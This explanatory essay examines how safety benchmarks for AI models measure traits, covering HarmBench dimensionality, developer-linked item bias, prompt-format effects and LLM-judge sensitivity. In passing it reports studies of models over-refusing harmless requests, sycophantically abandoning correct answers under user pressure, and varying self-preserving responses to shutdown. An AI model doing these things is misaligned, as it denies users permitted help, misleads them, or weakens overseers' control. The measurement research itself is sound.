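The 0.470 result probably reflects an estimation failure. The two-parameter model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but from the audit's figures it appears to have fitted much worse. The fair comparison is therefore between the best one-trait result, 0.322, and the three-trait result, 0.258. The three-trait model did better in all five splits. It also did better when every item had the same discrimination, with 0.263 against 0.330 for the one-trait model.

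A model with seven traits predicted the hidden results slightly better than one with three, but Stewart and colleagues preferred the three-trait model because it has fewer parameters. They claim that one trait is too few, but not that three is the true number.

The copyright trait was the most distinct of the three. It correlated at 0.45 with the standard trait and 0.60 with the contextual trait, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. The researchers think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it. A small model that helps with any dangerous request may still pass the copyright items because it cannot recite the text.

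The evidence for several traits is weaker without the copyright items, but some remains. A model with separate traits for standard and contextual items had a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for a single trait, and again predicted better in all five splits. The improvement raises the typical probability given to the actual result by only about one percentage point, so for many purposes a reader could treat standard and contextual items as measuring nearly the same thing.

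The extra traits need not be safety properties. The researchers hid individual responses rather than whole models, so the prediction could use each model's other answers. The pool also contains closely related models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. A habit that a few related models share would help predict the hidden responses and could look like a trait. If the habit is more common in one developer's models, it can also cause differential item functioning (DIF).

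### Thirteen flagged items, then one

The audit also tested for DIF between OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11, which had similar average pass rates on HarmBench (86.6% and 88.9%). Stewart and colleagues sorted these models into three bands by estimated refusal trait and applied the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to each item. They then simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, recorded the largest result in each, and flagged an item only if its result exceeded 95% of those maxima. If the simulations are realistic, there is a 5% chance of any false flag on the whole test.

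Matching the models on a single refusal trait produced 13 flags, or 17 with logistic regression. Matching them separately within standard, contextual and copyright items reduced the flags to one, or two with logistic regression. Matching within the seven subjects left two, or five with logistic regression, mostly on cybercrime.

Combining different kinds of items into one total score could explain the drop. Suppose A's models resemble G and B's resemble H. Among models with equal total scores, A's do better on every weapons item and B's do better on every lyrics item, although no item is biased. If the analyst compares only models with the same θ₁, the gap on weapons items disappears.

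A real difference between developers could produce the same drop. Suppose long scenarios confuse B's models, making all 99 contextual items 0.8 harder for them for a reason unrelated to refusal. Matching on the whole test would reveal at least part of this difference. Matching on the contextual items alone would underestimate the contextual trait of each of B's models by 0.8, and the flags would vanish. The researchers acknowledge that their trait estimates can absorb such differences because they come from the same items being tested.

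The responses are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but experiments could help. A tester could give B's models the same request with and without the long scenario, and check whether they can summarise the scenario correctly. For the copyright items, the tester could ask for passages from famous books that are out of copyright. A model that recites these but not passages from newer books is probably refusing, while one that can recite neither may not have memorised the text.

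A reader can compare the two developers separately on each type of item if the cause is aggregation, but those comparisons also favour one developer if the matching has absorbed a real bias. The single score fails Meredith's condition under either explanation, because two models with the same level of the overall refusal trait can still differ in their chance of passing some items depending on who built them.

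The fall from 13 flags to one also overstates the change. The audit reports a second, looser cut-off, set separately for each item, at which chance alone should flag about 20 of the 398 items. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 94 items at this cut-off under the single score and 50 after matching within item types. Differences linked to the developer therefore weakened but did not disappear. Some of the remaining differences may be spurious, because the simulations treat models from one developer as independent although they share much of their training. However, with groups this small, the strict cut-off would miss many moderate biases.

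These results come from one benchmark as HELM scores it, and the newest dated model in the pool is from November 2025. Scoring with HarmBench's own classifier, or with a looser rule for what counts as a pass, might give a different pattern.

### How many traits does safety have?

Studying how safety behaviours in general relate to each other requires more than one benchmark. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. They estimated one trait per model for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97.

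The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model with high refusal strictness does well on HarmBench and two other tests of harmful requests, but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

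The evidence for these names is weaker than the evidence that one factor is too few. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The contextual harm factor consists of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC. Only these two of the eight benchmarks are scored by string matching, which looks for particular words in the answer, so the shared scoring method may account for part of the factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise the loadings, and that "at least two" is the robust conclusion. When they analysed all 5,055 items directly, one criterion favoured two dimensions, while predictions for models left out of the fitting improved a lot up to three dimensions and only a little with a fourth.

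Their method could not have found the split inside HarmBench because it first assigned each benchmark a single trait. The direct analysis allowed items within a benchmark to differ, but the researchers summarised the loadings by benchmark.

Petrova and Burden (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many with several turns of escalating pressure. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites experience with a start-up accelerator when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into scores for 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, power-seeking and resistance to manipulation.

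Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. About 95% of the correlations were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variance, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden conclude that there is a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor in human intelligence research.

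Only self-preservation had a negative loading, −0.113. In the researchers' published example, a model scores 5 for supporting a kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that models with high general scores show slightly more self-preserving behaviour. The researchers interpret it as meaning they show less. But with 24 models, a correlation this small is indistinguishable from zero. A high general score therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how a model responds to shutdown.

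If different tests of a safety property measure the same trait, they should rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept agreed (convergence) and whether benchmarks for different concepts agreed less (discrimination).

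Safety benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, bias or safety detection, often disagreed, and some ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. On average, correlations between benchmarks of the same concept were 0.29 higher for capabilities, such as reasoning, than for safety. Results on individual items fit this pattern, since giving each benchmark its own trait improved predictions more for safety than for capabilities.

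Scores on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests correlated at −0.42 with scores on benchmarks for answering harmless ones. The correlation was negative both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were, on average, slightly more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks for other safety concepts. In BBQ, a well-known bias test, a model might be told only that Maria and John go to the gym, then asked who is strong. It can wrongly answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

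A concept such as bias may include several properties that need not occur together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) adds that benchmarks test attributes such as bias, truthfulness and sycophancy too differently to be compared with one another.

### Why the counts differ

The four studies analysed different things and used different standards of evidence.

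| Study | Models | What the researchers analysed | Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 HarmBench items | More than one trait | Prediction of hidden responses |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Trait estimates from eight benchmarks | At least two factors, probably three | Fit of the factor model |
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | Average scores on 37 behaviours | One general factor | Comparison with random data |
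| Desai and colleagues | 53 | Rankings on 48 benchmarks | Safety tests of one concept often disagree | Correlations between rankings |

The choice of items explains part of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours do not include over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests. A developer can raise a model's scores on many of these behaviours at once by making it more cautious. Fonseca Rivera et al. and Desai et al. both included tests on which too much caution lowers the score.

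Researchers can also treat the same inverse relation between benchmarks as evidence of one trait or two, depending on the analysis. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factor analysis, OR-Bench-Hard has a negative loading on refusal strictness, so a single factor covers both willingness to refuse harmful requests and reluctance to answer harmless ones. Desai and colleagues' item-level analysis assumes that a higher level of a trait raises scores on both benchmarks in a pair, so it cannot represent an inverse relation with one trait, and the same trade-off appears as evidence for two. Under either analysis, a higher position on refusal strictness does not simply mean a safer model.

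The choice of models matters because weak and strong models differ in many ways at once. Among the 19 models that had a score on a broad index of capability, Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated with that score at 0.72, so capability could account for about half of the factor's variation. Differences in capability probably do not fully explain their result, since the two studies that found less unity also included very weak and very strong models.

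*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions whose refusals were deliberately removed, which is one way to separate safety from capability. A judge rated how concerning and how bizarre each model's behaviour was. The concern ratings differed strongly between the safe and unsafe versions, while the bizarreness ratings depended on the model's size but hardly at all on whether its safeguards were intact. A factor analysis that included both ratings could find a common factor that reflects something other than safety.

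The scoring method can raise or lower the number of factors a study finds. Petrova and Burden used one judge for all 37 behaviours, so any bias towards a particular model's style would raise all its scores together and could make separate traits look like one. They compared their judge with two from other companies and found almost no bias towards Claude models, but this comparison would not reveal a bias that all three judges share. Where each benchmark has its own scoring method, as in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, differences between methods can look like separate traits.

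Desai and colleagues report that the use of a language model as judge predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. The comparison covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of the judge from other features that refusal benchmarks share. The result is a reason to test the effect of scoring methods directly, but it is weak evidence that they matter more than the property being tested.

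To test for a general factor, Petrova and Burden compared their components with those from random data. With 24 models and 37 behaviours, the largest component in random data can reach about 14% of the variance, so the test would miss a real second trait that explained 5% or 8%. Their result is good evidence that something pushes most of the scores up or down together, but weak evidence that there is only one trait.

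Agreement with the total score is a still weaker standard. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a single trait to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. The estimated traits ranked the models almost exactly as the total scores did, with correlations of 0.97 or more. This is useful for reproducing a leaderboard with fewer items, which is the paper's purpose. It does not show that HarmBench measures one trait, because both scores summarise the same responses and would tend to agree even if the items measured several traits.

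### A general factor is compatible with bias

Even an undisputed general factor would not show that a test works the same way for every developer. Petrova and Burden pooled all 24 models before looking for a general factor, and pooling alone can create one.

Suppose half the models come from developer A and half from developer B. Within each family, the 37 behaviours are unrelated, so a model that resists flattery is no more likely than its siblings to protect privacy. But A trains harder on everything, and its average on each behaviour is two within-family standard deviations higher than B's. In the pooled data, every pair of behaviours then correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 51% of the variance, and Cronbach's alpha is 0.97. Petrova and Burden found an average correlation of 0.54, a first component that explained 60.2% of the variance, and an alpha of 0.98. Their data may well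 contain a trait that also varies within families, but we can't infer that from these three numbers. Petrova and Burden mention that the factor could have arisen because developers apply similar training to many behaviours.

A factor that varies within families can still hide a biased comparison. Suppose each of the 37 scores is the sum of a general trait and noise, each with a variance of 1. A's and B's models have the same average trait, but a flaw in the scenarios lowers B's scores by 0.8 on nine of the behaviours. In the pooled data, the general component still explains 51% of the variance, while the component due to the flaw explains less than 3%, far too little to notice with 24 models. But B's average score across all 37 behaviours is too low by 0.2 standard deviations of the trait, so an analyst would report one strong factor and wrongly rank B below A.

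Petrova and Burden's averages may reflect such a problem. Anthropic's three models scored higher overall than OpenAI's four, about 4.5 to 4.1, but OpenAI's models scored higher on robustness to adversarial prompts, 4.43 to 3.92. All three robustness behaviours load positively on the general factor, so if the families differed only in that factor and scalar invariance held, the family with the higher general level should also score higher on robustness. The families may differ in a second trait, or the robustness scenarios may work differently for them. With so few models, chance could also explain the result.

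None of the four studies tested invariance by estimating loadings and intercepts separately for each family. Petrova and Burden had at most four models from any developer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models, but at most three Anthropic models had complete scores. They report no test of differential item functioning or invariance between developers. Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families to calculate uncertainty. This accounts for similarity among related models but does not test whether two benchmarks are related in the same way in each family. Stewart and colleagues came closest, with an item-by-item test for two developers.

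Finding several traits does not rule out a fair comparison either. If standard, contextual and copyright items each worked identically for every developer, the three separate scores would be comparable even though their average was hard to interpret. Combining different kinds of items distorts a comparison of models with equal totals only when the groups have different profiles across those kinds. The audit also compared closed models with open ones, whose average pass rates on HarmBench were 77.6% and 50.7%. It flagged no items at the strict cut-off, even under the single score. This gap is therefore not evidence of biased items, although the test would not have detected a bias that affected every item equally.

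## Do prompt format and the choice of judge change which model comes out ahead?

If a bias makes every item harder for one developer's models by the same amount, no analysis of a single response matrix can detect it. Prompt format can cause such a bias. A model that handles lettered options badly may lose points on every item of a multiple-choice honesty test. But testers control the format, so they can give the same models the same items in a second format and check whether the gap between the models changes. They can test the judge the same way, by having a second judge score the same answers.

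### Main effects and interactions

Suppose two models take an honesty test twice, once by choosing lettered options and once in free text.

| | Lettered options | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| A's lead | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The main effect of format is the change in the models' average score. Here that average falls by 4 points in free text, from 77 to 73. If both models had dropped by 4 points, A would have scored 76 and B 70, and A would still lead by 6. More generally, if each score is the sum of one number for the model and one for the format, the format's number cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's, so a main effect alone cannot reorder models, however large it is.

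A format-by-model interaction is a change of format that shifts some models' scores more than others'. With two models and two formats, the interaction contrast measures it:

(80 − 70) − (74 − 76) = 12 points.

A's lead also changes by this amount. The order reverses because 12 points is more than A's original lead of 6. If A had led by 15, the same interaction would have left it 3 points ahead.

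A lead can also shrink when the format affects both models equally. In the two-parameter logistic model with a = 1 and b = 0, AI models at θ = 2 and θ = 1 pass 88% and 73% of the time. If a new format lowers b by 2 for both, they pass 98% and 95% of the time. The lead falls from 15 points to 3 because both are close to the ceiling, but an equal shift cannot reverse their order.

Chance can also reverse the ranking, though. With 100 independent items, the standard error of the contrast in the table is 8.6 points, so a contrast of 12 points would not be surprising even if there were no interaction. With 500 items, the standard error falls to 3.9 points, and a contrast of 12 points would be good evidence of an interaction.

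A real interaction does not show whether one format is biased or whether A is less honest when it writes freely. The four scores can be summarized in four ways: A leads by 6 in one format, B leads by 6 in the other, the models tie on average, or A leads by 80 to 76 when each model uses its better format. A buyer whose customers type their questions should look at the free-text scores. The same reasoning applies to other changes in test conditions, including translation.

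### Rankings on capability tests

Most of the evidence on format concerns capability. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, traces it to 2023 work by Sclar and colleagues, in which changes to spacing, separators and capitalisation alone moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Such a swing in one model does not establish that rankings change. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues showed that leaderboards are sensitive to details such as the order of the answer options.

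In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, paraphrasing the question or padding the prompt with quotation marks. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

This figure counts any change, including a swap between two neighbours. The researchers also ran each test only once, and repeating the unaltered test would probably have produced some swaps too. The rank correlations are more informative. Among six models, two separate swaps between neighbours give a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and one model falling three places gives 0.66. For prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.87–0.91 when the researchers split words or put spaces around punctuation, but 0.63–0.67 when they padded the prompt with quotation marks or line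 breaks.

The next table shows how unevenly the alterations affected four of the tested models. Each number is the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by any alteration of a given type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Padding | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.8 | 5.7 |

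Padding hurts Llama far more than GPT-5, while paraphrasing hurts only GPT-5 noticeably. We therefore can't correct a leaderboard by giving each model a single robustness score.

Sometimes the cause of an interaction is known. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions about images in 48 formats, which combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They controlled for option order. In the most extreme comparison, LLaVA-OV rose from second-last to first on one dataset, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points.

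Models process text in chunks called tokens, and some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A is never a separate token. Models with such tokenisers often lost accuracy in the affected formats. Gemma 3's tokeniser always kept the letter separate, and its accuracy varied least. These formats put some model families at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to understanding images.

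Changing the prompt format reversed the ranking of two models less often when the gap between them was large. In a follow-up on another of the five datasets, the larger of two Gemma 3 models led by 11 points on average and scored higher in all 48 formats. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models led by 3 points on average and scored higher in 41 of the 48.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, report that model rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, between a ranking that used HELM's usual prompt and one that used each model's best score from five prompting methods. The models in the second ranking therefore did not all use the same prompt, and picking the best of five scores also favours scores that are high by chance. Their data do allow some comparisons between models given the same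 prompt. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, for example, asking for step-by-step reasoning had very different effects on two models.

| | Usual prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 83.1% |

The contrast is 10.5 points, more than four standard errors, and the order reverses. On a test of medical calculations, the same change raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 21.0% to 35.3%, while o3 Mini went from 34.0% to 34.2%. o3 Mini already reasons before answering, so the new prompt added little. The usual prompt was unfair to Claude if the test is meant to measure what a model can do when it works through a problem, but not if it is meant to measure what users get from a plain question.

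Psychometric methods can analyse thousands of formats at once. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, presents a statistical model called PrismEval that treats each prompt configuration as a group. Ordinary DIF methods work poorly with so many groups. They also usually attribute a change in an item's pass rate at equal θ to the item, but a new format can change both item difficulty and the capability that a model shows. PrismEval estimates a general effect for each feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options, and then identifies items whose difficulty shifts in ways these effects do not explain.

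The dissertation applies PrismEval to five open models and 6,005 configurations from a dataset Habba, Arviv and colleagues introduced in *DOVE*. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were systematically more sensitive than others, which is a format-by-model interaction. Only a small set of tasks shifted unusually in difficulty, apparently because they were ambiguous. Deleting those tasks would therefore probably leave most of the interaction in place.

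### Evidence that format matters less

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation arose because rigid scoring rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The researchers conclude that modern models are more robust to changes of template than people had believed.

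That is good news about the models, but a leaderboard that uses rigid scoring can still rank them wrongly. If one model tends to write "the second option" where another writes "B", a program that accepts only letters will penalise the first model. But scoring errors don't explain every result. Rosenthal and colleagues found that failures to follow the answer instructions did not account for the reversals in their study.

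Format effects can also be small compared with the differences between models. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), 15 models summarised 850 European legal documents under three prompts of increasing detail. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

Individual models moved by up to seven places in the ranking. The 15 models' scores span 0.242, so neighbouring models are 0.017 apart on average. A change of 0.034 can therefore move a model past two others, or more where the scores are crowded. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.683, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order between two prompts on average. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart, and most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking. Dalerci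 and colleagues recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

More detailed prompts reportedly raised scores in general, from an average of 0.673 to 0.694. A uniform rise would have left the models in the same order, so the swaps in rank must come from interactions between model and prompt, random variation or both. Running each prompt several times would help to separate the two.

### Refusal and sycophancy tests

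Studies of alignment tests often change the content of a prompt along with its format, which makes their results harder to interpret. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating format in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. Automatically graded tests usually tell the model to reply in a fixed form, such as a single letter, and the researchers varied where that instruction appeared.

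One experiment used 36 multiple-choice questions that two small Qwen models both answered correctly when nobody objected. Moving the instruction from the user's objection to the original question raised the rate of caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. These effects differ by 26.8 points (interaction contrast, p = 0.0059), so moving one sentence in a benchmark could noticeably change how these two models compare.

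The question sample is small, and the two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording. In a second experiment, with free-form answers and identical wording, moving the instruction lowered caving by 5.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B and made no meaningful difference in Qwen3-4B, which suggests a much smaller interaction. All of these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

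Gupta and colleagues also varied how the user objected. The user either asked only whether the model was sure or named a different answer. On multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised the rate at which the model gave that answer by 48.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 14.1 points in Qwen3-4B. Part of this rise may be mechanical, since a model that caves when no answer is named can switch to any of the other options. Still, a benchmark that names an answer will make Llama look more sycophantic relative to Qwen3-4B than one that does not.

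This second interaction is less clearly a bias. Sycophancy means yielding to a user's opinion, so a model that yields mainly to specific suggestions may be sycophantic in a different way. The same question applies to *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), which presented the same situations to nine open models in eight versions. One version was neutral, six added a social cue from the user, such as confidence, a request for reassurance or distress, and one told the model to judge independently. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made models more agreeable, while the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. Some models agreed with the user under almost every cue, while others were moderately agreeable under the neutral prompt but changed a lot with the cue. Which model looks more sycophantic can therefore depend on how the user talks, but responding to such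 cues is part of what the test should measure.

Their sensitivity score can be high either because a model responds to social pressure or because it answers erratically. Each answer is labelled 1 if sycophantic and 0 if not, and the score is the average difference between an item's labels across all pairs of the eight versions. An item with sycophantic answers in exactly four versions gets the maximum, 0.57. A model that answered at random, with a 50% chance of a sycophantic answer each time, would have an expected score of 0.5. The consistent direction of some effects is better evidence that the cues matter.

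*MinorBench* (2025) varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and counted how often six models refused requests unsuitable for children. Without child-safety instructions, most models refused fewer than 10% of the requests. Stricter instructions sharply increased refusals in nearly all models, but reasoning models such as o3-mini lagged behind. A ranking of models tested without such instructions may not hold once they are added, so a company that plans to use them needs results obtained with them.

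*SSP-Bench* (2026) tested whether models answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, using an existing set of requests and a newly generated one. GPT-4o fell from third place on the existing set to ninth on the new one, and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. Claude 3.5 answered about 67% of each set and came last on both. These changes in rank may reflect the choice of requests rather than the format, so they do not show a format-by-model interaction.

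Format hardly mattered in one of Eliav's experiments, in which five models answered questions about a long invented text presented as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. The models rarely accepted false premises (8.3% of the time at most) and never invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts. Because every model's error rate was near zero, format could do little to change their ranking, but the test also showed little difference between them. In Eliav's other experiment, models had to follow up to 160 rules at once. Placing the rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

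A large average shift in scores between formats is weaker evidence that format changes the ranking of models. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gringras in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved measured safety by 5 to 20 points. Such a shift is a reason not to compare scores across formats, but it changes the ranking only if it differs between models.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

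When a language model scores free-text answers, its instructions become part of the test. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 different prompts. Half of the prompts asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and half for one overall assessment. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert and an equal number did not. Each of these four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

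The next table shows the share of answers judged harmful under three of the prompts that gave the judge the expert role.

| Tested model | Claim by claim, wording 1 | Claim by claim, wording 3 | Overall assessment, wording 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 18.7% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
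| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The first two columns differ only in wording, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 grows from 1.9 points to 13.5. Between the first and third columns, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap places in the ranking, and MiniMax M2's rate falls while every other model's rises. The judge read the same answers each time, so none of these changes can come from the tested models.

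The overall order was fairly stable. The average Kendall correlation between rankings of the six models was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs changed order. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt, and the reversals mostly involved models in the middle. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two prompts in 84% of the resamples.

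A stable ranking is little help to a company that applies a fixed threshold, because a main effect of the judge prompt's wording is enough to change whether a model passes. If the limit for release were 20% harmful answers, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the judge prompts and fail under nine.

Most of the disagreement concerned copyright. The share of copyright answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Without copyright, the average harmful rate could have varied by at most about 3.5 points. The judge's prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, and it is unclear how this applies to a paraphrased song lyric. Rewording the prompt seems to have changed how the judge applied this definition to copyright answers. A clearer definition might remove much of the instability,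 though Zhang did not test this. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which prompt was most accurate.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) studied paraphrased instructions more broadly, with five judges and 12 datasets. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when a judge scored the same answers repeatedly under the same prompt, but averaged about 0.40 across five paraphrases. Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80, so the paraphrases affected the judges much more than the humans.

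Higher agreement on individual answers did not always come with more stable rankings. The judges agreed least on general response quality, with a kappa of 0.28. Yet when that kind of judge was used to rank four models on everyday dialogues, all five paraphrases gave the same order. Kappa was higher, at 0.47, for the correctness of answers to reading questions, but the average Kendall correlation between rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o finished anywhere from first to third.

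One explanation is the difference between main effects and interactions. A paraphrase that makes the judge stricter with every model by the same amount has only a main effect, which lowers agreement on individual answers but doesn't change the models' order. If the paraphrase affects some models more than others, that interaction can reorder models that are nearly tied, even when it is small. A little noise can do the same, and the researchers ranked the models on samples of 100 answers, which are too small to separate nearly tied models reliably.

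### Changing the judge

Changing the judge model can matter more than rewording its prompt. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies identical instructions for scoring transcripts of 1,946 calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. The models scored each transcript on 13 measures, and the average rank correlation between two judges was 0.52. It was 0.85 for the positivity of the language, but only 0.32 for integrity. A precise rule did not help, as the correlation was 0.23 when the judges had to count specific words and divide by the length of the text.

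They divided the variation in scores into three parts:

- 34.4% came from differences between transcripts that the judges agreed on.
- 33.4% came from some judges giving higher scores than others in general, which is a main effect of the judge.
- 32.2% came from judges responding differently to particular transcripts, which includes the interaction and any random error.

These shares indicate how much it helps to average several judges. Only the third part can change the order of the transcripts, so the reliability of a ranking based on k judges is roughly

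34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/k).

This gives 0.52 for one judge and 0.88 for seven. For the scores themselves, the main effect of the judge also counts as error, and the formula becomes

34.4 / (34.4 + 65.6/k),

which gives 0.34 for one judge and 0.79 for seven. With all seven judges, Boustanifar and Mansouri found that rankings reached 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, but scores reached it on only five. Panels of judges are therefore better suited to ranking than to fixed thresholds. Newer models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

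A benchmark has an advantage over this study because it averages many answers from each model. If a judge overrates or underrates answers at random, averaging 400 of them reduces the error by a factor of 20. But if the judge consistently underrates a model's answers because of their style, averaging more of them will not reduce that error.

To study why judges disagree, Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each score 200 answers on several measures. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of a single judge. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score for faithfulness to the source on 90% of the answers. It rejected causal claims that the source did not state outright, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. If one tested model often draws such inferences and another mostly quotes, the choice between these judges could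 decide which model ranks higher.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate answers from its own model or model family. Romanou and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 on this bias. A judge that scores its own answers highly isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. In Dalerci and colleagues' test, all three judges gave Mistral-Large-3's answers the highest scores for factual correctness, so the high scores Mistral gave its own answers were probably deserved.

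A better test has two judges score the same answers. Suppose a judge from family A gives A's answers an average of 8.2 out of 10 and B's answers 7.6, while a judge from family B gives them 7.5 and 7.7. The interaction contrast is

(8.2 − 7.6) − (7.5 − 7.7) = 0.8.

Both judges read the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out of the contrast. The contrast is evidence that at least one judge favours its own family or is unfair to the other, but it does not identify which one. B is ahead by 0.2 if only A's judge is biased, and A is ahead by 0.6 if only B's judge is. Averaging the judges puts A ahead by 0.2, which is correct only if the two biases are equally strong. Human scores or other independent evidence would be needed to determine which judge is biased and by how much.

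Dalerci and colleagues found no statistically significant self-preference in any of their three judges, but their test had only 40 answers from each judge's own model. If scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, comparing 40 answers with 160 others has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 0.12. The result makes strong favouritism by these judges less likely, but the test would usually miss a bias of 0.03, which could still move a model past its neighbours in a close ranking.

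Comparing different prompts for one judge cannot reveal self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the tested models in Zhang's main experiment, so any leniency towards its own answers could have affected all 12 rankings in the same direction, and they would still agree with one another.

Human labels can reveal such a bias, but only if testers compare them with the judge's verdicts separately for each model. Huang and colleagues report that their GPT-4 judge agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 500 answers, but an overall figure like this can hide a large difference in the judge's accuracy between models. Suppose A and B each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the judge recognises 95% of A's refusals but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B declines less directly. If the judge makes no other mistakes, A will score 85.5 and B 72. The judge classifies about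 89% of the answers correctly, but its errors create a 13.5-point gap between two models that refuse equally often.

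## Does a translated safety test measure the same thing?

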